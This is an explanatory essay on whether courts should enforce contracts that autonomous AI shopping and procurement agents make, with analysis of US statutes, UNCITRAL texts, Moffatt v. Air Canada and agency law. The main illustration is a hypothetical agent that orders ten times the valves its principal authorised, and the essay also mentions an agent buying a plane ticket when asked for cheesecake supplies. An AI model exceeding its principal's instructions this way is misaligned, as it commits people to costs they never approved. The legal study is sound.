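# Whether contracts formed by autonomous AI agents should be enforceable in court

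## How an AI agent makes a contract and what enforcement means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing orders or accepting terms, without a person approving each one. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which AI agents choose, negotiate or pay for someone else. The person or firm the agent acts for is the principal. The other side of the deal, which may have its own agent, is the counterparty.

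The legal difficulty is consent. Contract duties rest on voluntary consent, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Contract Law* explains, whereas the duties of tort law (the law of accidents and other civil wrongs) apply without it. When software picks the seller, quantity and price without its principal (the person or company it acts for) reviewing the purchase, a court must decide whether anyone consented, and to what.

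### From an instruction to a deal

The process starts with an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for a flight under $400. The agent's software sends the instruction to the AI model, along with the principal's settings (a spending cap, an address, a stored card) and a list of available actions. The model returns an action, such as a search, and the software carries it out and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the agent submits an order or stops. Unlike a vending machine, which always gives the same output for the same input, most AI agents are not deterministic, so the same instruction can lead to different orders at different times.

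Most consumer purchases by agents happen on websites. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's running count of agent orders with its merchants, distinguishes two ways agents check out. Some agents, including Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok, use the shop's own pages as a customer would, filling the cart and entering card details. ChatGPT's checkout and Google's agent use a commerce protocol, a channel through which the shop hands its checkout directly to the software. Orders placed through shop pages rose from 15% of agent orders on Forter's network in early September 2026 to 80% in the last week of November. Meta introduced Muse between those dates. This shift matters legally because a shop may not know that no person is present when an agent uses its pages.

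Agents also deal with people. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts with its suppliers, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). In these negotiations, the supplier's representative can ask questions and can usually tell that the other side is software.

Contracts with AI agents on both sides are rarer. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model, Claude, interview them for a few minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how they liked to bargain. Their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings in an office chat channel, haggled and closed deals without going back to a human for approval. In the run whose deals were carried out, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants met afterwards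 and exchanged the goods, so the question of whether a court would enforce the deals never arose. Anthropic added that it would not recommend deploying agents this way in the real world.

### How common agentic commerce is

AI agents have placed few orders so far. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that most shoppers used AI to help them choose, but that agents placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150 in 2026. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) puts the agents' share of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday at under 1%. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders over the same days, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). The article compares this with the $40 billion in total payments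 that Stripe handled a year earlier, a ratio of about one to 2,000.

But agent orders on Forter's network have grown quickly, to 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season and 16 times the level of early September 2026. The first figure is so large mostly because the base was close to zero, but the sixteenfold rise in three months is more meaningful. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for purchases people made directly, and over those three months 4% of agent orders came to more than $1,000.

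People say they are willing to delegate far more to AI than they actually do. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, which Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite in an essay on rules for AI agents, 42% of consumers said they would let AI shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. These numbers cover consumers and leave out most purchases between firms, where a single mistaken order can run to six figures.

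### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract normally forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. In one negotiation in Anthropic's experiment, a seller's agent listed an old folding bike at around $75 and said the price was open to discussion, which invited offers but was not quite an offer itself. The buyer's agent offered $55. The seller's agent replied with $65, a counter-offer that legally ended the $55 offer, and the buyer's agent accepted. If two people had typed those messages, most lawyers would find that the last one formed a contract. Acceptance does not need words, either. A Virginia court opinion repeats an old rule that people can offer and accept by word, act or conduct, and clicking a button is conduct.

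Courts decide whether the parties agreed by asking what a reasonable person would take their words and conduct to mean. The standard teaching case for this objective test is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia in 1954. Over whiskey in Zehmer's restaurant in December 1952, Lucy offered $50,000 for Zehmer's farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later testified that he was bluffing to make Lucy admit he did not have the money, and that he had whispered this to his wife. The court enforced the sale. Zehmer had discussed the terms for about forty minutes, had rewritten the agreement when Lucy objected to the wording, and had signed it without telling Lucy he was joking. The court held that a contract does not require mental assent, and that a secret intention matters only if the other party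 knows of it.

Some scholars think this overstates the role of appearances. Solan (2007), in *Contract as Agreement*, points out that courts enforce a deal both parties meant to make even if an outsider would have missed the promise, and refuse to enforce one that neither meant, however serious the document looks. On his account, appearances decide the outcome only when one party did not mean to commit and the other actually and reasonably believed that he did. *Lucy v. Zehmer* fits this account because the court found that Lucy believed Zehmer was serious and had good reason to.

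Zehmer wrote the words himself, but when an agent sends an order, the principal may never have seen it. A court then also needs a rule of what lawyers call attribution, which treats what a system did as the act of a particular person or firm. The objective test determines how a reasonable supplier would read an order, but not whose order it is. Solan's condition is also hard to apply when both sides use agents, because there may be no person on either side who believes anything about the deal when it is made.

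Statutes on automated contracts are decades old, so Anthropic went too far when it wrote of its experiment that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The law firm FBT Gibbons observes in *Contracting by Agent* that courts need not decide whether a machine has intentions before holding a person to a deal the machine made. The firm is more concerned with when the user assents, and to which terms. In ordinary online shopping, a person looks at the product, sees the terms (or at least a link to them) and clicks, all within a few minutes. With an agent, the user might give a broad instruction on Monday and the agent might pick a merchant on Thursday, by which time the price and the refund terms may have changed. FBT Gibbons expects the hard cases to be mundane, such as a non-refundable fare on terms the traveller never read, or a replacement product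 that turns out to be a subscription.

### What a court does when a deal goes wrong

The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, the standard summary of US contract law, defines a contract as a promise "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy" (quoted in the textbook *Contracts, Condensed*). Enforcement means giving that remedy. Sometimes the court orders the losing side to perform, as one court ordered the Zehmers to hand over the farm. For ordinary goods, it usually awards money, and the amount depends on the purpose of the award.

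In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer tells its agent to buy 1,000 valves at up to $12 each, for a total of at most $12,000. Overnight the agent orders 10,000 at $11 on non-cancellable terms, for a total of $110,000. The supplier buys the valves at $10 each to fill the order. By morning the market price has dropped to $8, and the manufacturer refuses delivery.

Expectation damages put the injured party where performance would have put it. For a buyer who refuses goods, the American rule is in section 2-708 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute on sales that the states have adopted with local variations. As the New York State Senate's *Seller's Damages for Non-acceptance or Repudiation* sets it out, the seller recovers the contract price less the market price at the time and place for delivery, with adjustments for incidental costs and for expenses saved. Leaving those adjustments aside:

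10,000 × ($11 − $8) = $30,000

The supplier paid $100,000 for the valves and can resell them for $80,000. With the $30,000, it makes $10,000, the same profit it would have made if the manufacturer had taken delivery and paid.

Reliance damages cover only what the injured party lost by acting on the deal, which here is the $20,000 drop in the value of the stock. The supplier breaks even but does not get the profit it expected. Restitution is narrower still, returning only money or goods that one side has handed over under a failed deal. Here there is nothing to return, because the manufacturer has neither paid nor received anything.

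| What the court orders | Manufacturer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation damages | loses $30,000 | gains $10,000 |
| Reliance damages | loses $20,000 | breaks even |
| No enforcement | loses nothing | loses $20,000 |

Every row adds up to a loss of $20,000, because the market price of the 10,000 valves fell from $10 to $8 each. A court can't undo that loss. It can only decide who bears it and whether the supplier also gets its profit.

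The choice between expectation and reliance matters more if someone catches the error early. Suppose the manufacturer spots the order at midnight and cancels it before the supplier has bought any valves. If the price then falls to $8, expectation damages are still $30,000, but the supplier's reliance loss is zero. Solan argues that full expectation damages can overcompensate when a party commits itself by accident and finds out before the other side has done much in reliance on the contract. His argument is weaker once the supplier has bought the stock, as in the original example, and the two measures then differ only by the $10,000 profit.

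A court may refuse damages for different reasons, and Clark's *Void Voidable And Unenforceable Agreements* gives the traditional definitions. A void agreement has no legal effect, and the law treats it as never having been a contract. A voidable contract binds one side, while the other may keep it or cancel it. An unenforceable contract is valid, but neither side can successfully sue on it. Lucy described an agreement of this last kind. By his account, Zehmer had agreed years earlier to sell him the farm for $20,000, but only by word of mouth, and then backed out. Courts generally won't enforce a contract for land unless it is in writing.

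The differences matter once money has moved or prices have changed. If the valve order is void and the manufacturer has paid a deposit, it can recover the deposit through restitution. If the order is merely unenforceable, the supplier cannot sue for the rest of the price but may well be able to keep the deposit, depending on why the court will not enforce the order. If the manufacturer may cancel at will, it can wait to see how valve prices move. It will cancel if the market price falls to $8 and keep the deal if the price rises to $14, which leaves it $30,000 better off than buying at the market price. The supplier has no matching right to cancel. In all three cases, it remains legal to use an agent and to honour a deal that one made.

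### Five views of who is bound

On one view, the deal binds whoever uses the agent, whatever the agent agreed to, and the manufacturer owes the $30,000. A narrower view holds that the deal binds the user only within the agent's authority, meaning the power the user gave it, or appeared to give it, to make commitments on the user's behalf. The case then depends on the instruction to buy 1,000 and on what the supplier could have known about it. A third view is that no contract exists until a human assents to the particular deal, so the manufacturer, who was asleep, owes no damages. A fourth would make the AI agent itself the liable party instead of the user, perhaps through a new kind of company that people own and agents run. The supplier would then have to collect from whatever assets the agent holds. The last view is that the dealing should stay legal, but courts should enforce the order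 only if the agent met set conditions, and should otherwise leave the loss with whoever suffered it.

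## The view that whoever uses the agent is bound

On this view, the manufacturer in the valve example owes the supplier $30,000, even though it told its agent to buy 1,000 valves and the agent bought 10,000. The agent is equipment, so the firm is responsible for the orders it places, just as it would be for what a machine produces when left running overnight. The statutes on automated contracts also treat the agent as a tool, but they fall well short of requiring this result, and supporters of the view sometimes read more into them than the drafters put there.

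### Why the user should carry the risk

The manufacturer was better placed than the supplier to prevent the loss. It picked the software and wrote the instruction. It could have set a $12,000 limit in its purchasing system, outside the AI model, to block larger orders, or made the agent wait for a person's approval before doing anything unusual. The supplier could do little except telephone to check, and automation would save little if suppliers had to do that for every order. A rule that puts the loss on the manufacturer gives it a reason to set the limit next time. The manufacturer also keeps the savings from buying overnight without staff, so it is hard to see why its suppliers should bear the occasional disaster.

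The supplier saw an order from a customer's account at a sensible price, but not the manufacturer's instruction to its own software. If the contract depended on that private instruction, no supplier could tell from an order whether it was binding, which is the problem the objective test exists to solve.

In *Agentic...Zombies?*, a 2026 review of an article that argues against enforcement, the contracts scholar Hoffman adds worries about the burden on courts and how firms would respond. He and Bridget McCormack imagine a procurement agent that completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over one weekend. A court that had to ask what somebody really agreed to in each of them would be busy for years. Hoffman also expects that if "my agent did it, not me" became a clean defence, firms would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents did. They could honour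 the orders that turned out well and disown the rest, which amounts to a free right to cancel.

The argument from control is weaker when users rent their agents, as most do. The AI company trains the model, another firm may build the software around it, and the user only types instructions and adjusts a few settings. In its guide to the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national statutes, UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, accepts that users now have limited control over how these systems are programmed and operated. It leaves the user free to sue the provider, but Hoffman notes that AI providers' terms already disclaim all warranties and the accuracy of the output, so that claim may be worth little. The argument still supports binding the manufacturer, because it has some control over the agent, while the supplier has none and never chose the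 provider or agreed to its terms.

### The American statutes

The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), completed in 1999 by the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for states to adopt. Hoffman counts 49 states that have adopted it, with New York the exception. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as any program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it, so an online bookshop's checkout counts as one.

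The law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* that UETA covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically. Courts can infer that agreement from conduct, and a supplier that takes orders through an online portal has plainly given it. UETA excludes wills and most of the law of payments but covers sales of goods, including valves.

Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's enactment of the uniform rule, two electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Under the second paragraph, a contract between a person and a machine may form when the person does something they are free not to do, and knows or has reason to know that doing it will make the machine complete the deal. The third paragraph of the uniform text leaves the terms of the contract to the rest of contract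 law. The word "may" means that Section 14 allows two programs to make a contract but does not decide whether two particular programs have made one.

If no person was awake when the order went out, the intention to buy needs explaining. The drafters say in their official comment that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine." In effect, they move the intention back from the moment of the order to the moment when someone set the system up. This works well for the software they had in mind. If a carmaker programs its computer to order 500 brake pads whenever stock falls below 200, it means to place each order in the sense that it decided in advance exactly when such orders should go out. The explanation works less well for the valves, because nobody at the manufacturer ever decided to buy 10,000 of them.

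Section 9 ties an electronic record, such as an order, to a particular firm. The record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the comment, a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, "i.e., the tool, of the person", and the drafters said they wanted to make sure that nobody attributes the record to the machine instead of the person "operating or programing" it. In 1999 the operator and the programmer were usually the same firm, or a firm and its contractor. Now the manufacturer operates the agent and an AI company has done most of what might be called the programming, and the drafters left no guidance on choosing between them. A court would almost certainly choose the manufacturer, because it was the one buying valves, but the court would be relying more on common sense than on the text.

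The comment gives three examples of acts that count as a person's own. The person types their name on an emailed purchase order, their employee types it "pursuant to authority", or their computer, "programmed to order goods upon receipt of inventory information within particular parameters", sends the order. An order for ten times the requested quantity doesn't match the example of an employee acting with authority or a computer staying within its parameters, so the comment does not clearly support holding the manufacturer to it. The comment doesn't clearly rule that out either, because section 9 allows proof of attribution "in any manner", and an order sent from the manufacturer's own system with its own credentials is strong proof.

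Even if a court finds that the order was the manufacturer's, the supplier does not automatically win, because the court must then decide the order's legal effect. Under section 9(b) of UETA, that effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties, and on other law. Section 10 has a separate rule for some errors in electronic transactions.

Congress passed the federal counterpart, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), in 2000. Under 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), a court may not deny effect to a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

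Hoffman writes that E-SIGN "says the same thing" as section 14 of UETA, and on the need for human review it nearly does. But E-SIGN's proviso depends on attribution and contains no test for it, so a court has to find one in section 9 of UETA and the ordinary law of agency in 49 states, and in New York's own statutes and case law there. A manufacturer that argues "this order was not legally ours" is therefore disputing whether the condition for applying E-SIGN is met, not E-SIGN itself. How far E-SIGN limits what states may add to their own rules is a separate question, which matters for the view that courts should enforce only when conditions are met.

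### The international texts

Article 12 of the UN Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 was the first international rule to deal expressly with contracts between machines. It covers contracts between an automated system and a person, or between two automated systems. A court may not refuse to enforce such a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in each of the system's actions or the resulting contract. The Convention applies only between parties in different countries, and it excludes purchases for personal or household use. According to UNCITRAL (2026), 21 countries had joined by 1 September 2026, including Singapore and Russia but not the United States.

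Unlike the older texts, the Model Law that UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024 expressly defines automated systems to include those that operate "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner". The drafters therefore knowingly included software whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. UNCITRAL explains in the guide that they avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that the software has a will of its own.

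Article 5 restates the Convention's rule more broadly. It protects contracts that automated systems form and individual actions connected with a contract, such as an offer, a change to an order or an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. An optional paragraph extends the same protection to contracts that software performs.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a binding procedure for attributing actions. Two firms might agree, for instance, that any order with a certain digital key counts as the buyer's. Without such an agreement, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court may not refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected. Other law determines the legal consequences of attribution.

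"Uses" is a better word than UETA's "operating or programing", since it points at the customer and not the AI company. It can still be unclear who the user is. UNCITRAL's guide, at paragraph 66, directs a court to look for the person with "the strongest link to that action" and lists what may count:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself
- who got the benefit
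- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' past practice

Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on a booking platform to find a flight, and the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket. The platform deployed the system, set its parameters and earns a commission, all of which favour attributing the purchase to the platform. But the traveller gave the instruction and gets the seat, and most courts would probably hold the traveller bound because the purpose of the contract was to carry them. If the assistant had instead bought 200 seats for the platform to resell, the platform would be bound. The guide adds that the user need not know about the system's individual operations and that nobody has to establish the user's state of mind. It also explains that Article 7 does not displace the law of agency, so the person to whom a court attributes the action may turn out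 to have been acting for someone else.

According to UNCITRAL, Article 7 only attributes an output to a person, so that it cannot be attributed to the machine, and leaves liability to other law. In the same guide, UNCITRAL endorses something close to the strict view as a starting point, stating that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the output. But that statement introduces Article 8, an optional provision that relieves a party of some unexpected actions, so the drafters evidently thought a country might reasonably want an exception.

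Under Article 10, a party does not escape the consequences of breaking a rule of law just because it used an automated system. According to the guide, this extends to breaking a binding contract. If the manufacturer's payment software fails to pay for properly ordered valves, the manufacturer is in breach, and the software is no defence. The drafters considered adding a duty to make sure that the system itself complied with the law, but dropped it because the firm running the system may not be a party to the contract.

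Article 7 is only a recommendation for now. The UN General Assembly, in *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), recommended that all states consider the Model Law when they revise their legislation, but no enactment appears in UNCITRAL's records so far. UNCITRAL's September 2026 table has no column for the Model Law, and the countries that UNCITRAL (2026) listed as enacting its model laws during 2025, including China, Malaysia and Mauritius, had all enacted other texts. A country could still have adopted a few of the articles without notifying UNCITRAL. The provisions may also become law as part of a broader text. In a May 2026 note, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) outlined a single text that would merge the Model Law with five older instruments on electronic commerce, with one chapter on electronic contracting and automated systems.

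### What "on the sole ground" does

Most of these texts, in similar wording, bar courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it or because an electronic agent took part. Courts can still refuse on any other ground the law already allows.

UETA's official comments illustrate the logic with emails, to which the word "solely" also applies. One person emails an offer to buy widgets for delivery next Tuesday, and the other emails back to accept. A court may not reject this contract solely because it consists of emails, but it will still decline to enforce it because neither message states a quantity, which American sales law requires in writing. If the emails said "100 widgets for $1000," they would meet that requirement.

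In the same way, a buyer whose agent placed an order can't win by proving that nobody read the order. The buyer can still argue that the seller lied to the agent, that a term is unconscionable or forbidden by a consumer statute, that the order was a mistake the seller ought to have spotted, or that the agent had no authority to make the deal. It can also point to a clause in its framework agreement that requires a human signature above a certain amount, which is close to an example UNCITRAL gives in the guide.

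It is harder to say whether a court may give weight to the lack of human review when it isn't the only ground. Read literally, "sole" permits that. A court could refuse to enforce a deal because nobody reviewed it and also because the other side knew that nobody would and slipped in an extraordinary clause. The principle of non-discrimination in UNCITRAL's guide is meant to avoid having one law for human contracts and another for automated ones, which suggests that courts should give the lack of review little weight. But the guide also allows for laws that restrict automated systems "on grounds that are peculiar to automated systems".

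Under the American statutes, Hoffman writes, "whatever the agent did, in legal effect, the deployer did." The statutes do treat the agent's act as the deployer's, but people can sometimes escape even contracts they typed and signed themselves, on grounds of fraud or mistake. The statutes put the agent's user in roughly the same position. They don't require the deal to bind the user in every case, so anyone who wants that result has to argue for it from control, benefit and certainty.

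### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a firm's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot there told Moffatt that a traveller could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards, by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the site with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused.

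The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this a remarkable submission and wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". (Hoffman attributes these words to the airline, but they are the tribunal's description of what its argument implied.) In February 2024 the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

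Moffatt v. Air Canada is good evidence that a tribunal will reject a firm's attempt to blame its software, but it is weak authority on contracts. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the terms of one. Carelessness is irrelevant under the strict view, which would bind the manufacturer however careful it had been. Air Canada also relied on its conditions of carriage without putting them in evidence, so the decision does not show how the case would have gone if a term had contradicted the chatbot. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, and a human passenger bought the tickets.

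Sympathy also favored holding the software's user responsible in this case, which won't always be true. A large company had put the software in front of a bereaved customer and wanted the customer to pay for the software's error. If the customer's own shopping agent had misread the airline's policy, the rule "you are responsible for your software" would have produced the opposite result. Hoffman, writing in 2026, still cites only this decision for his remark that the case law "isn't waiting for the philosophy to settle".

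### Whether AI agents need rules of their own

Some scholars think the existing law is enough. In *Autonomous systems*, Zhai (2026) considers three supposed difficulties: the legal status of such systems, the validity of their contracts and the treatment of their unexpected outputs. Zhai concludes that none of them calls for a special legal regime, because ordinary contract doctrines are flexible enough. Eliza Mik, a contract scholar in Hong Kong, reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 article whose title calls some of these problems "non-existent". However sophisticated the program, a person is trading through it, and contract law already has rules for people who trade. UNCITRAL's drafters worked on the same assumption, which is why the Model Law is ten short articles rather than a code.

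The objection is that lawmakers wrote the rules for programs that did what they were told. The drafters' comment to UETA says the Act assumes that an electronic agent can perform "only within the technical strictures of its preset programming". It also quotes a 1996 law review article on programs that might one day learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and leaves courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly if that happens. Courts can easily extend the definition to AI agents, but the reasoning behind it doesn't fit them. "Intention flows from the programing" was a fair description of a stock-control system, but not of a language model that another company trained and that may give a different answer tomorrow to the same instruction.

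UNCITRAL's guide also warns that treating automated contracting as ordinary electronic contracting with fewer people may overlook obstacles, especially with AI systems that make complex choices. It notes a renewed debate over whether the output of a non-deterministic system expresses its user's will. Hoffman supports enforcement but thinks the doctrines lawyers would fall back on "were written for human salesclerks and their half-dozing supervisors, not LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI inside most agents).

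If an AI agent's order was unpredictable, the strict view can't rest on the argument that the manufacturer intended it. But the view can also rest on the argument that the manufacturer chose to run a risk for its own profit, and unpredictability hardly weakens that argument and may even strengthen it. Any firm that deploys an AI agent knows, or should know, that the agent will sometimes do something strange, so it takes that chance, much as it does when it sends out a new salesman it hasn't trained very well.

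### The valve order

The statutes pose little obstacle to the supplier's claim. Under section 14 of UETA, a contract could form while everyone at the manufacturer was asleep. The order came from the manufacturer's system, so a court would probably attribute it to the manufacturer under section 9, which would also satisfy the proviso in E-SIGN. Article 7 of the Model Law gives the same result, because the manufacturer was using the agent to buy valves and its surprise at the number is not a defense. On the strict view, the court would then award the supplier $30,000, and the manufacturer could try to recover the money from the software company.

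It is less clear that the argument from risk justifies the whole sum. If the aim is to keep the supplier from bearing the manufacturer's risk, $20,000 in reliance damages would put the supplier back where it started. The other $10,000 is profit on a sale that no person at the manufacturer wanted. The case for more than reliance damages is weaker still if the manufacturer cancels at midnight, before the supplier has bought any valves, because everything the supplier then recovers is profit. Supporters can reply that contract price less market price is easy to calculate, whereas a supplier may struggle to prove what it did because of one order, or which other customers it turned away. That is a fair point about most orders, but not a very good one about the midnight cancellation.

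A careful manufacturer could also limit the damage in advance. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on their own procedure, and a framework agreement requiring a person to confirm any order above $12,000 would have stopped this order from taking effect. Without such an agreement, $30,000 is in dispute, of which $3,000 is for the 1,000 valves the manufacturer asked for and $27,000 is for the 9,000 the agent added.

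## The view that the user is bound only within the authority given

On this view, courts should apply the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to software as well. If a human clerk had ordered the 10,000 valves, a lawyer would first ask what the clerk had the power to do, and agency law has detailed rules for deciding that. The manufacturer would probably be bound by an order for the 1,000 valves it asked for. It would owe damages on the other 9,000 only if its own conduct had made the larger order look authorised.

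### Authority the principal gave

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an act when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. The boss never mentioned cost, but the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, because the job was urgent and a reasonable person in the assistant's place could have thought the boss would approve. Lawyers call this implied authority, and it also covers the ordinary steps a task requires. In 1999 a federal court in Texas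 held that authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

The same test limits what an agent may do. OpenAI researchers imagined an AI agent that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. No sensible assistant would think the boss wanted that, so the purchase falls outside the agent's authority, even though nobody had forbidden it.

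An AI agent's beliefs, if it has any, are of little use to a court. The court would have to ask what a reasonable human buyer would have understood from the same instruction and the same data. For the valves the answer is easy, since nobody told to buy 1,000 would think the firm wanted 10,000. But if the instruction had been "keep us well stocked with valves, at no more than $12 each", a reasonable buyer who saw a good price might well have bought 10,000. The manufacturer would then owe the whole $30,000 without any further doctrine, because a principal who gives an agent broad discretion is bound by reasonable uses of it, including ones it regrets.

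For this reason, the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises payment providers and merchants to specify the type of transaction, the spending limits, the permitted merchants, the timing, and how far the agent may decide things the user did not mention. A hurried user is most likely to leave that last item blank.

### Authority the principal appeared to give

The supplier never saw the instruction to buy 1,000, so agency law also considers the supplier's position. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized, based on something the principal said or did. A private limit on the agent's authority makes no difference if the outsider neither knew of it nor had reason to know.

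An English court went further in *Watteau v Fenwick*, reported in 1893. The brewers who owned a beerhouse had told its manager not to buy cigars, but he bought some on credit from a seller who thought the manager owned the beerhouse. The court made the brewers pay because a beerhouse manager would usually have authority to buy cigars. Many lawyers dislike the decision, since the seller had never heard of the brewers and can't have relied on anything they did.

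Courts have not yet settled what conduct creates apparent authority for software, but the ordinary rules suggest that it depends on what the firm has led the supplier to believe. A manufacturer that registers its agent on the supplier's ordering portal, gives it the firm's log-in and pays for its first thirty orders without complaint has given the supplier good reason to believe that the agent may place orders. A firm that has only let a trial version email a few suppliers for quotes has given them much less reason to believe this.

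The size of past orders matters too. If the manufacturer had bought about 1,000 valves a month for two years, a non-cancellable overnight order for 10,000 should prompt a reasonable supplier to call and check. If this was the manufacturer's first order, the supplier had no past orders to compare it with, and $11 was a sensible price. The same private instruction might therefore protect an established customer but not a new one.

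Under agency law, a clerk can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. If a clerk tells a supplier "I'm cleared to spend $200,000", the supplier still needs some sign of that authority from the firm itself. This rule is hard to apply to a program, because the attribution rules in the last section treat a message from the firm's software as the firm's own act. If an AI agent sent the same message, it would count as the firm's statement, and the supplier could rely on it. The authority view limits liability only if courts treat the software, for this purpose, as separate from its user.

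Apparent authority also fits badly on shop websites, because a shop that thinks the customer is ordering in person has no belief about an agent's authority. The *Restatement* has a fallback called estoppel. A person who carelessly lets an outsider believe that a transaction is the person's own can be liable if the outsider justifiably acts on that belief and would suffer a loss as a result. Handing a log-in to poorly supervised software looks like this kind of carelessness. The supplier that bought 10,000 valves to fill the order would have a claim, but a supplier that got the cancellation at midnight, before buying anything, would not.

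### When the agent goes too far

When a human agent exceeds their authority, someone usually still has to pay, because the agent is liable too. A person who claims to contract for someone else implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If the clerk had neither actual nor apparent authority to order the 10,000 valves, the supplier could sue the clerk for the profit it would have made if the manufacturer had performed the contract. If the clerk had apparent but not actual authority, the manufacturer would have to pay the supplier and could then claim its loss from the clerk.

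Desai and Riedl list what an agent such as the clerk may face for overstepping, from losing reimbursement and accrued pay to punitive damages for disloyalty. If the agent stays within the authority given, the principal must repay the $150 for FedEx and cover the cost of any lawsuit that results from doing the job. An outsider who doesn't know that there is a principal, or who it is, can also hold the agent to the contract.

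None of this works on software, which has no money to lose. Desai and Riedl write that the standard computer-science model of an agent includes no consequences for exceeding its instructions. A supplier who fails to prove authority can therefore recover from the clerk, but has nobody to recover from if the agent is software. Clerks rarely have $27,000 to spare, so the difference is smaller in practice, but a professional broker or buying agent with insurance could well pay.

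### Whether software can be an agent in law

The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent in the legal sense, and treats an unforeseen malfunction like the malfunction of any other instrument. Desai and Riedl agree that software can't be a legal agent, because agency begins with mutual consent, which a program can't give, and because the penalties that agency law uses to discipline agents have no effect on a program. In their terms, a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, whereas a software agent is a tool that extends what its user can do.

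If a court treats the agent only as an instrument, the authority view fails. The order is then the manufacturer's own act, and asking whether the agent had authority makes no more sense than asking whether a fax machine did.

Supporters of this view reply that courts can apply agency law to programs without making them legal persons. The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the doctrine of authority could determine which of a program's contracts bind its user, although they also thought the law might eventually have to make such programs legal persons. Lauren Scholz, in "Algorithmic Contracts" (2017), proposed treating some contracting algorithms as "constructive agents" of the firms that run them, mainly so that the firms could not escape the contracts the algorithms make.

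Noam Kolt is more doubtful. In "Governing AI Agents" he uses agency law to describe what can go wrong when an agent knows more than its principal or has wide discretion, but finds that the usual remedies don't transfer easily to software.

Desai and Riedl would use agency law only to identify harms, and would leave engineers to prevent them. They point out that an online purchase needs the cooperation of the seller, who decides what outside software can do through its API (the channel through which one program sends requests to another) and so can refuse a strange order before any contract exists. The valve supplier could do this through its portal, and a supplier that accepts tenfold orders with no check is partly to blame. The argument is weaker for shops where agents order through the ordinary web pages, because the seller may not know there is anything to refuse.

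Courts can probably apply the part of agency law that this view needs. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the supplier reasonably believed, and neither requires anything of the program. Courts would have to leave out the loyalty rules, the agent's liability and the penalties, which require an agent that can understand and pay. American statutes don't rule this out, because attributing an order to the manufacturer doesn't settle its legal effect.

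### How many valves

If the supplier can show apparent authority for the whole order, the manufacturer owes the full $30,000, as it would on the strict view.

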